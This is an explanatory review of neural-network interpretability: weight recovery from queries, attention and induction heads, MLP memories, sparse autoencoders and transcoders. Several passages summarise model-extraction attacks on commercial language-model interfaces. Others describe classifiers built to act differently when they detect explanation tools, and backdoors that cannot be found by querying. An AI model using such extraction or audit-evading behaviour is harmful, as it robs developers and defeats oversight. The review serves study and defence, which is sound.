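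| Neurons per layer, from input to output | Weights and thresholds | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,151 | about 280,000 | 19 seconds |
| 40-50-60-10 | 5,720 | about 5.9 million | 6 minutes |
| 784-64-64-10 | 55,050 | about 8.4 million | 44 minutes |

For the largest network, Shen and colleagues estimate that their copy's outputs differ from the original's by at most about 10⁻⁸. In three runs not shown in the table, they supplied each neuron's correct sign instead of recovering it.

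These attacks need the network's exact numerical scores. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, used only the winning label, such as "dog" or "cat", to recover trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. Their copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of labels. But they knew the architecture in advance, and they measured agreement on 100,000 inputs of random noise, so agreement on real images may differ. Labels also can't determine the scores, because doubling every score leaves the winner unchanged. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) extends label-only recovery to convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition. For fully connected networks, its experiments used the true weights of all earlier layers when attacking a later one.

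Rounding is another obstacle, since a kink is hard to locate if the outputs are imprecise. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery with 64-, 32- and 16-bit numbers. Using all of a network's outputs rather than just one improved the estimates, especially at 32 bits. At lower precision, trying to refine the estimates could make them worse, because the method no longer reliably recognised when two points lay on the same straight piece. Rolnick and Körding concede that a developer can defeat their method by adding noise to the outputs.

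These attacks are harder to use on a language model because they all move an input by tiny amounts, while the user of a language model can only swap one token for another. GPT-2 small also has no kinks to find, because its GELU function is smooth. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024) use a method that doesn't need kinks and also works for GELU. They train several networks larger than the target to imitate it, then look for neurons that appear in all of them. The method overestimated the size of layers by less than 10%. But they point out that nobody had shown any such method to work at large scale, and GPT-2 small has more than 2,000 times as many weights as the largest network in the table.

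Some recent results cover attention on its own. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) describes a method that starts with a single-token input. The attention head has nothing else to attend to, so its one attention weight is always 1, whatever its queries and keys are. The output then depends only on how the head transforms values, which a researcher can find by solving linear equations. The researcher can then use one input with several suitably chosen tokens to find how the head computes its attention weights, provided that the value matrix has full rank, meaning that it loses no information. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) describes its own setting as somewhat simplified. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) discusses an extension to a one-layer transformer, but the extension assumes that an algorithm for learning the MLP block is available.

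Someone who recovered all of a language model's weights from its outputs would still have to work out the learned mechanism, as Wang and colleagues did for GPT-2 small. Recovery does offer some reassurance to people who study those weights. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023) argue in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* that an interpretation of a network's layers is more meaningful if no other weights could have produced the same function.

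### The width of a language model

A language model's width, which is part of its architecture, is fairly easy to find from its outputs alone. GPT-2 small computes its 50,257 logits by multiplying a vector of 768 numbers by a fixed matrix, and other language models do the same with vectors of a different width, d. Every logit vector is therefore a combination of the matrix's d columns, so the logit vectors from any number of prompts span at most d dimensions.

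A language model with a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of 2 could have a final matrix whose rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The vector (3, 1) then gives the logits 3, 1 and 4, and the vector (−1, 2) gives −1, 2 and 1. The third logit is always the sum of the other two, so every vector of logits lies on the same plane. Someone who saw only the logits would notice this and could conclude that the width is probably 2.

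For GPT-2 small, we could collect the logits for 1,000 prompts in a matrix with 1,000 rows and 50,257 columns. Its rank, the number of independent rows, can't exceed 768, the model's width. Because of rounding, the rows won't fit into 768 dimensions exactly, so we look for the point after which each extra dimension accounts for almost none of the variation. The rank is only a lower limit on the width, since a model might not use all of its dimensions. If an interface returns probabilities instead of logits, we can get the differences between logits by taking the logarithms of the probabilities and subtracting one token's value from all the others.

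Two groups have applied this argument to commercial models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, confirmed widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for OpenAI's older models ada and babbage. For less than $20, they also recovered each model's final matrix, up to an unknown change of coordinates. They found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo but didn't publish it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated that width at about 4,096. OpenAI's interface returned scores only for the few most likely tokens, but users could reconstruct the rest because it let them raise the scores of tokens they chose. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make this harder.

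In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), Finlayson and colleagues use another part of the architecture, the normalisation step before the final matrix. This step puts every vector on the surface of an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere), and the matrix maps that surface to another ellipsoid in the space of possible outputs. They propose using the exact shape of this second ellipsoid to check which model produced a given set of scores.

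The rank argument works only because we already know that the model ends in a matrix multiplication. We can't learn from it how many layers or attention heads the model has, or what any of them do.

### Explaining one answer without looking inside

People who want an explanation usually want to know which parts of the input mattered for a particular answer, which is a more modest aim than recovering the network. Model-agnostic methods estimate this by changing the input and recording how the output changes, so they work with any architecture. Two of the best known are LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, and SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

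An invented model scores film reviews, with positive numbers for favourable ones. It gives "not good" a score of −3, and we want to know how much each word contributed. The table shows its score for every subset of the two words. The last column shows the scores of a second model, which adds 1 for "good" and subtracts 4 for "not".

| Words kept | Model's score | Adding model's score |
|---|---|---|
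| None | 0 | 0 |
| good | 4 | 1 |
| not | −1 | −4 |
| not good | −3 | −3 |

LIME deletes words at random, records the model's score for what remains, and gives more weight to versions closer to the original. It then finds the weighted sum of words that best fits the scores. If we give equal weight to all four versions made by keeping or deleting "not" and "good", the best fit assigns +1 to "good" and −4 to "not". If we halve the weight for every deleted word, "good" gets 0 and "not" gets −5. If we reduce the weight very steeply with each deletion, the values approach −2 for "good" and −7 for "not". The word "good" can therefore seem to help the review, make no difference or hurt it, depending on the weighting. Each value correctly summarises the scores under one weighting, but a user who sees only one value won't know that it depends on this choice. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau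 and von Luxburg proved that LIME finds meaningful features when the model is linear, but that badly chosen settings can make it miss important ones.

SHAP uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. We add the words in every possible order and average the change each word makes to the score. If "good" comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 4. If it comes after "not", it lowers the score from −1 to −3. The average of +4 and −2 is +1. For "not", the changes are −1 and −7, which average −4. The two values add up to −3, the difference between the scores for the full review and for no words at all. SHAP removes the choice of how far to look, but somebody still has to decide how to represent a missing word. Longer texts have too many possible orders to try them all, so software estimates the average from a sample.

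LIME and SHAP query the model on inputs that people would rarely write, such as sentences with half the words missing. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They built classifiers that decided by race alone on real data, including criminal justice records, but switched to a harmless feature when they detected the artificial inputs that the explanation methods generate. The explanations often pointed to the harmless feature. Even a model built without intent to deceive may behave differently on broken sentences than on normal ones.

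Shapley values also lose information even when every query is accurate. The two models in the table have identical values, +1 for "good" and −4 for "not". But deleting "good" from "not good" raises the first model's score from −3 to −1 and lowers the adding model's score from −3 to −4. A user can't tell from the values which will happen. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for any method that meets two conditions. Its values must add up to the change in output, and its values for the sum of two models must equal the sums of the values for each model. For reasonably flexible models, such a method can do no better than random guessing at questions about how the output would respond to a change in the input.

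The theorem also covers Integrated Gradients, which calculates its values from derivatives inside the network, so this weakness isn't specific to output-only methods. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that someone with a definite question should often just query the model repeatedly. In the example, anyone who wants to know how the output changes without the word "good" can delete the word and run the model again.

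### From a sample to the whole function

Fefferman's theorem requires every output of a network, and testers only ever have some of them. Vlačić and Bölcskei note that knowing a function on a finite set of inputs can only increase the number of networks that fit. For the ReLU network f in the earlier example, it is easy to construct a rival. Add three neurons that together compute

10⁶ × [ReLU(x − 10) − 2 ReLU(x − 10.001) + ReLU(x − 10.002)].

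Two networks could give the same output for every input except those between 10 and 10.002, where the difference between them rises to 1,000 and falls back to zero. A tester who tried every whole number would get the same outputs from both.

A tester who knew that the network had only two neurons could rule out any further kinks straight away, because two neurons can produce at most two kinks and the first six queries had already located kinks at 1 and 3. Knowing this fact about the architecture lets the tester draw a conclusion about infinitely many untested inputs. The successful attacks on larger networks rely on similar knowledge. Even Shen and colleagues assume that the target consists of fully connected ReLU layers.

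Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give conditions under which two ReLU networks with the same architecture must agree everywhere if they agree throughout some region of inputs. The agreement in that region must be exact. They cite a proof that networks' outputs can get arbitrarily close to zero for every input while their weights grow without limit. A copy with almost the same outputs as the original can therefore have very different weights.

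A tester who knows nothing about the architecture can still draw statistical conclusions from a model's outputs. If a model passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in a thousand inputs of that kind. This is often all that a user needs. But a model that fails once in a million inputs would have a 99.7% chance of passing the same tests, and the calculation doesn't apply if users choose inputs differently from the testers. Searching harder doesn't always solve the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some implanted behaviour can't feasibly be found by querying.

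## Attention heads: what they compute and what their weights explain

The formula for attention makes it easier to work out from the weights what a head does than what most other parts of a network do. Elhage and colleagues point out that one set of weights determines which positions a head copies from, and a separate set determines what it copies.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

Let xᵢ be the normalised vector at position i. The head's score for copying from position j to position i is

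sᵢⱼ = xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ / √d

The softmax turns these scores into attention weights aᵢⱼ, and the head then adds

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_V W_O

to the vector at position i. The query and key matrices affect the result only through their product, W_Q W_Kᵀ, so nothing changes if we double every query and halve every key. The value and output matrices likewise matter only through W_V W_O. There is therefore little point in trying to interpret a head's queries or values on their own. A researcher can study the query-key product to learn where the head attends, and the output-value product to learn what effect that has.

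If we record a head's attention weights on one input and hold them fixed, the head's output is a weighted sum. In a model with no MLP blocks, every logit is then a sum of contributions from individual tokens, apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation. This decomposition doesn't work for MLP blocks, because their GELU function isn't linear.

Elhage and colleagues trained small models without MLP blocks to see how much they could read from the weights. In a one-layer model, each head works directly on the token embeddings, so we can write its two products as tables over the whole vocabulary. One table shows how strongly "in" attends to an earlier "keep", and the other shows how much attending to "keep" raises the logit of "mind". With about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. In their view, the tables leave no mystery about the algorithm but contain far too much detail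 for anyone to remember.

The tables explain why a single head that has learned "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also make the errors "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Both "in" and "at" have to attend to "keep", say with a weight of 0.5, and "keep" has to raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay", say by 4 at full weight. The head then adds 2 to both logits after either "keep … in" or "keep … at", because what it copies from "keep" doesn't depend on which word is attending.

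Elhage and colleagues often found errors like this in their one-layer models, but they chose striking examples and didn't measure how much the errors hurt performance or whether larger models make them. A tester could notice from outputs alone that "keep in bay" was too likely. But the error comes from the architecture, since a network that scored all three words together wouldn't have to make it.

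### An induction head, step by step

By one summary measure, ten of the twelve heads in a one-layer model mainly copied earlier tokens to places where they were likely to fit. A two-layer model can learn a better method, the induction head, which copies the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared.

Suppose the tokenizer splits "Dursleys" into "Durs" and "leys". A text has "Durs" at position 3, "leys" at position 4, and "Durs" again at position 20. The model has to predict the next token.

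1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at position 4 attends to position 3 and copies information about "Durs". The vector at position 4 now shows that the token there is "leys" and that the token before it was "Durs".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the "Durs" at position 20 and compares it with keys that describe each position's preceding token. Position 4 matches.
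3. If the match gets a score of 8 and the other nineteen positions get 0, the softmax gives position 4 a weight of e⁸/(e⁸ + 19), or about 0.99. The head copies "leys" from there and raises its logit.

Induction heads work even when the tokens don't form words. When Elhage and colleagues repeated a sequence of random tokens three times, the heads still attended to the right positions, which they couldn't have done by relying on common word pairs.

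This method needs two layers. In a one-layer model, the key at position 4 depends only on "leys" and its position, so the score can't reflect whether "Durs" came before it. Attending to the earlier "Durs" at position 3 doesn't help either, because that position has no information about later tokens such as "leys". More heads in the same layer wouldn't help, since they run in parallel and can't use one another's results. A one-layer head can learn from training data that "leys" tends to follow "Durs", but an induction head can complete a pair that occurs for the first time in the prompt.

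Elhage and colleagues checked this account against the weights of a two-layer model. The induction heads' query-key products favoured matching tokens, and their output-value products raised the logits of the tokens they copied. The team later found a bug in the code behind one figure. The corrected figure showed that two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to several recent tokens, but the previous-token head was as important as before.

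GPT-2 seems to have another way to do this. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes evidence that a head in an earlier layer attends from the current "Durs" back to the previous one and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. This works because GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained don't, so they can't use this method. Both methods predict "leys", so we have to know how a model represents position to tell which one it could be using.

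### How much induction heads explain

Language models usually predict tokens late in a text better than early ones, because they have more preceding text to use. Olsson and colleagues called this improvement in-context learning and asked whether induction heads produce most of it. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. They followed 34 models through training, the largest with about 13 billion parameters.

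In models with more than one layer, the improvement jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 makes the right token about 1.5 times as probable. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

Induction heads would also cause the changes seen in individual predictions. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" after its first appearance. They got worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

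Induction heads and in-context learning could still appear together for some other reason. For example, the models might learn at that point to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other useful mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture. They gave each head a trainable number α, which mixes the key at each position with the key before it:

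kⱼ ← σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

The function σ keeps the mixing proportion between 0 and 1. With this mixing, the key for "leys" can contain information about "Durs" without needing an earlier layer. One-layer models then did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before.

Olsson and colleagues used their account of the mechanism to work out what one-layer models lacked, and when they added it, the models gained the missing ability. This is good evidence that the architecture matters, and it is the kind of controlled comparison needed to test Baroni's view of an architecture as a theory. But the experiment shows only that induction heads are enough to produce a large improvement, and large models might have other mechanisms as well.

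Olsson and colleagues also ran more than 50,000 tests in which they removed a single head. In small models without MLP blocks, nearly all in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLP blocks, the result was only suggestive, because heads and MLP blocks might produce in-context learning together. Removing a single head can also understate its importance if another head has a similar function. They had no such tests for their full-scale models, and only about 15 snapshots of those models' training. They rate the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as medium and correlational.

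The mechanism plausibly does more than repeat text. In a 40-layer model, when the prompt contained the same sentence in English, French and German, one induction head attended to the corresponding next word in another language. Another helped classify phrases such as "July lion" and "blue pear" by their pattern, with about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right kind. The team couldn't read the mechanism from the weights of such large models. They instead identified induction heads by what each head did with repeated random tokens, which amounts to a behavioural test of one component.

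### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so they look like a list of how much each word mattered, and researchers used to display them as explanations. *Attention is not Explanation*, a 2019 paper by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, challenged this practice. Jain and Wallace thought that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and a different set of weights shouldn't lead to the same prediction.

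Attention often failed both tests, according to Mondal and Jagtap's review, *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026). The weights agreed poorly with measures based on gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. Jain and Wallace could also move most of the attention to different words with almost no effect on the prediction. According to *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023), they used simple recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with an attention mechanism added, rather than transformers.

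An invented example shows how the second result can happen. A model that scores film reviews gives "brilliant" a weight of 0.9 and "moving" a weight of 0.1, and both words have a value of +2. The score is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2, and it stays the same if we swap the weights. We can't tell from the weights alone which word mattered, because the effect of attending to a word also depends on what the model copies from it.

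Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. A real network has to use the same parameters to compute the weights for every review, so it may be unable to produce an alternative set of weights that works for one review. They also rejected the demand for a unique explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) follows them in holding that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one.

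The reply is right about uniqueness, because on Woodward's definition of causation, attention weights can affect a prediction even if one particular change to them makes no difference. But many users of attention maps want to know whether the model would have made the same prediction without the highlighted words, and Jain and Wallace showed that the maps aren't a reliable guide to that.

Disagreement with gradients is weaker evidence against attention, since gradients can mislead too. When an induction head puts 99% of its attention on "leys", a slight change to the key there hardly affects the weight. Elhage and colleagues note that a gradient can therefore hide the importance of the "Durs" before it, even though replacing that "Durs" with another word would remove the match.

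Attention weights have the same limitation. The induction head's weights correctly show that it copied "leys" from position 4, but the weight on position 3 is close to zero, even though position 3 determined where the head attended. A head can also put a large weight on a token that has little effect on its output. When an induction head finds no match, it attends to the first token in the text but copies almost nothing from it. Elhage and colleagues conclude that attention weights are easy to interpret when a head acts alone, but become misleading when heads in one layer affect those in another.

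### Attention in deep models

Recent work on deeper transformers supports that conclusion. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained transformers to predict simulated time series, where they knew which earlier values influenced which later ones. Attention weights identified these influences fairly well in one-layer models but poorly in deep ones, although a method that traces predictions back through the whole network could still recover them. These models didn't process language, and the test compared attention with the process that generated the data, while a model might predict the data well without following that process. Still, we should expect this contrast between shallow and deep models if later layers work on vectors that already combine many tokens.

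One response is to follow attention through all the layers, as in attention rollout, a method Mondal and Jagtap describe that multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. It agrees with models' predictions better than the raw weights do. In the "Dursleys" example, it would multiply the induction head's weight of 0.99 on position 4 by the previous-token head's weight on position 3, giving "Durs" a large share of the credit. This is better than ignoring "Durs", but multiplying the weights amounts to assuming that the model copied "Durs" to the end of the text, when the model used it only to find "leys".

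In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) accept that attention weights don't directly determine a model's output, but argue that they carry useful information and that a good explanation should use mechanisms central to the architecture. They multiply each weight by its gradient, discard negative gradients, average over all heads and layers, and calculate Shapley values from the result.

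These Shapley values describe a simplified version of the model, so they can be inaccurate even though they use a central part of the architecture. Eggen and colleagues concede that the values are only as faithful as the simplification. In one of their versions, the value of a group of words is the sum of the words' separate scores. Each word's Shapley value then equals its original score, so this version can't represent an interaction like the one between "not" and "good".

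Testing whether highlighted words mattered requires an intervention, such as removing them. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a test by Serrano and Smith, who removed words in order of supposed importance and recorded how soon the model's decision changed. Rankings that combined attention with gradients did better than rankings based on attention alone. *Explainable Statute Prediction* similarly removes the most-attended sentences from a legal case and checks whether the model still predicts the same laws. Both tests use the model's internals to choose what to remove, but only its outputs to check whether the choice was right. Wang and colleagues intervened on the heads themselves in GPT-2 small.

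### When heads share keys and values

Interventions can also mislead researchers who overlook what the architecture makes them remove. Many newer models use grouped-query attention instead of ordinary multi-head attention, so several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a key-value head. Designers introduced this to save memory during text generation, but Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that it also makes circuits much easier to find.

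Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use ordinary attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks were to choose the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, to complete repeated sequences of random tokens, and to recall facts such as the capital of France. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to remove, in order of importance, to cut each model's performance by 80%. The facts column includes only facts that all three models in a family knew.

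| Model | Query heads per layer | Key-value heads per layer | Names | Repeated tokens | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 5 | Couldn't do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 16 | 16 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The Qwen models needed fewer removals on every task, whatever their size. Venkatesh concludes that attention type predicts a circuit's concentration better than parameter count does. If so, a design choice made for efficiency would greatly affect how easily researchers can study the model.

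The counts aren't comparable, however, because removing one key-value head silences all the query heads that share it, which is six in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven in the other two Qwen models. If the six removals on the repeated-token task fall in six different groups, they silence 36 query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 42 in Qwen2.5-7B, more than the 22 and 28 that the Pythia models of similar size needed. The difference on shared facts is too large to explain this way. But when Venkatesh tested each model on all the facts it had learned, Pythia-6.9B needed only four removals, fewer than the seven query heads in one Qwen2.5-7B group.

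Removing a component can also ruin a task even if the component isn't a circuit for that task. In each of the two larger Qwen models, one first-layer group was the most important both for choosing names and for recalling facts, so it may do something that almost any task requires. Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer as a control and found no damage, but this doesn't test that possibility. A better test would be to check whether removing the first-layer group also ruins the model's predictions of ordinary text.

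Some of the measurements also have problems. The smallest Pythia model gave the right name only about 1.3 times the probability of the wrong one, so it had little performance to lose. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper gives the number of removals needed for factual recall as one in its table and eight in its text. The two families also differed in training data, tokenizers and training methods, and Venkatesh worded the factual questions differently for each.

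Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it. Olsson and colleagues made this kind of comparison by changing only how heads compute their keys, so their result is better evidence about the effect of architecture than a comparison between Pythia and Qwen.

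## MLP blocks: stored associations and neurons with many meanings

GPT-2 small's MLP blocks contain about 57 million of its 124 million weights, twice as many as its attention heads. Although GELU makes these blocks harder to analyse than attention, we can still write each one as a sum over its 3,072 neurons. Neuron i has an input vector kᵢ, which is a column of W₁, and an output vector vᵢ, which is a row of W₂. Apart from a constant, the block adds

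Σᵢ GELU(x·kᵢ + bᵢ) vᵢ

to the residual stream, where x is the normalised vector at one position. The product x·kᵢ is large when x points in a similar direction to kᵢ. Each neuron therefore detects one pattern in x and adds its own fixed vector in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present.

### Neurons as memories

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) points out that this sum resembles attention, with kᵢ as the key and vᵢ as the value. An attention head computes its keys and values from the text, but an MLP block's are weights, which are the same for every text. Geva and colleagues therefore propose that the block is a memory, in which each key matches a kind of text and its value makes the words that tend to come next more likely.

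They tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the first nine layers, the passages mostly shared a superficial feature, such as ending with the word "substitutes". In later layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows. The test was lenient, because a pattern only had to occur in three of the 25 passages and the students didn't see passages that activated the neuron weakly.

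To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues treated each one as if it were the model's final vector and calculated which word it favoured. In the upper layers, this word matched the next word in the passage that activated the neuron most for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% by chance. Keys and values are therefore connected, but for most neurons the connection isn't a simple rule for the next word. One of the exceptions, a neuron in layer 15, favours "part", which is the next word in 92% of the 50 passages that activate it most, including one that ends "owing in large".

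A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked word wasn't the top-ranked word of any single neuron. So even if we could interpret every neuron as a memory, we would have to combine hundreds of them to explain one prediction.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

If MLP blocks store facts, we might expect to change a fact by finding the block that stores it and editing that block. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests this using causal tracing. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. If we add random noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name, the probability drops to 0.1%. We then rerun the model on the noisy input, but replace the MLP blocks' results at a few neighbouring layers with those from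 the run without noise. If the probability recovers, those results carried information about the fact.

ROME, an editing method, changes a fact by altering W₂ in one block. Let h be the block's neuron activations when the model reads about the Space Needle. ROME replaces W₂ with W₂ + cᵀu, where c and u are two vectors, so the block's output for h changes from hW₂ to

hW₂ + (h·c)u

If h·c is 1, the output shifts by u, and we can choose u so that the model answers "Paris". The output stays the same for subjects whose activations are at right angles to c. ROME uses statistics about many other subjects to limit the side effects.

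Meng and colleagues chose which layer ROME edits by averaging causal tracing results over many facts. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing also predicts the best layer for editing an individual fact, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Edits at layer 6 achieved on average 99% of the possible increase in the probability of the intended false answer, and edits at every other layer they tested except the last achieved over 96%. But tracing located many of the facts outside the layers researchers usually edit. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results increased this only to 94.8%.

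These edits nearly always worked, which may have left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and using other editing methods. Across all these tests, the choice of layer accounted for 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

They suggest an architectural explanation. Every block adds its result to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer may override what other layers contribute. If so, a successful edit doesn't show that the model stored the fact in the edited layer, although researchers have often used edits to confirm such claims. Tracing could still correctly identify where the model carries the information, which is a different question from where an edit would work.

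### Three features in two neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. This can work if few features are present at once.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, n₁ and n₂, and has to represent whether a text is about cooking, football or law.

| Topic of the text | n₁ | n₂ |
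|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 1 | 0 |
| Football | 0 | 1 |
| Law | 1 | 1 |
| Cooking and football | 1 | 1 |

The next layer can recover the topics with three neurons:

cooking = ReLU(n₁ − n₂)

football = ReLU(n₂ − n₁)

law = ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1)

For a text about one topic, the correct neuron in the next layer returns 1 and the other two return 0. A text about both cooking and football produces the same activations as one about law, so the next layer wrongly identifies it as being about law. If each topic occurs independently in 1% of texts, only about 3 texts in 10,000 have more than one topic. A network that makes this rare mistake can represent three topics with two neurons.

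Anyone who studied n₁ alone would find that it responds to both cooking and law. The three features are still present as directions, with cooking along one axis, football along the other and law along the diagonal. Larger layers have room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles, so the features interfere with one another less. Training determines which of these directions a network uses, so knowing the architecture isn't enough to interpret the network's neurons.

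### Replacement parts and what they miss

Researchers try to find the directions by training a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. It converts a vector of activations x into a longer list of features f, and then tries to reconstruct x from them:

f = ReLU(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = fW_dec + b_dec

Training rewards the autoencoder for making x̂ close to x and penalises it for having many features active at once. In the two-neuron example, an ideal autoencoder would learn the formulas for cooking, football and law as its three features.

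Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature found this way in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether a text names it in one of several languages or only describes it. When researchers amplified this feature, Claude brought up the bridge whatever the topic, even when asked which McDonald's food had the most calories. So at least some of these features affect what a model does.

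An accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features are right, though. For the text about cooking and football, the ideal autoencoder reconstructs both activations perfectly, but it does so with the law feature instead of the cooking and football features. The penalty encourages this mistake because it is smaller for one active feature than for two.

An autoencoder also doesn't explain how an MLP block computes its result. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that each feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so tracing features through a block can produce an unmanageably large circuit. They instead use a transcoder, which predicts the block's output from its input through a wider layer with few active features. Researchers can then trace the computation through the transcoder instead of the block.

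*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared both replacements with the original neurons. The table shows the results for a middle layer of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. The description score measures how well another language model can describe what activates a feature and then predict the feature's activity from that description. For the last row, one annotator examined 50 features of each kind without knowing where they came from.

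| Measure | Original neurons | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the block's output reproduced | 100% | 69.9% | 63.7% |
| Description score (1 is perfect) | 0.710 | 0.782 | 0.790 |
| Features with a recognisable pattern | 14 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 27 of 50 |

The autoencoder thus missed about 30% of the variation and the transcoder about 36%. For a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an autoencoder missed about 41%. We don't know whether the missing part is noise or something the model needs.

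Ye and colleagues conclude that the replacements have only a limited advantage over the original neurons. The description scores are close, and they varied so much that the differences may mean little. But the original neurons scored only slightly better than neurons in an untrained network with random weights, which scored 0.679. The annotator also found no clear pattern in 36 of the 50 original neurons, whereas Geva and colleagues' students had found one in every neuron they examined. The two groups studied different models and used different standards, so how readable neurons seem depends partly on what counts as a pattern. The annotator found recognisable patterns most often in the transcoder's features, but 16 of those 27 features responded only to surface details, such as a particular word or punctuation.

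Ye and colleagues also found that 66% of the transcoder's features had no close counterpart among the original neurons. They worry that the transcoder may have invented some of these features. Superposition would also produce a mismatch, since a feature spread over many neurons needn't resemble any one of them. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't distinguish between these explanations.

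Errors can accumulate when researchers replace every block. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the output of the MLP block in their own layer and those in all later layers. When they replaced all the MLP blocks in an 18-layer test model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of the prompts. They selected prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure for ordinary text could be higher.

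### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company was selling at the time. One of their examples was the sum 36 + 59, which Claude correctly completes with 95.

The researchers found two main paths that run in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer by combining features for "near 36" and "near 60" to activate a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 together activate a feature for that pair of digits, which then activates one for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

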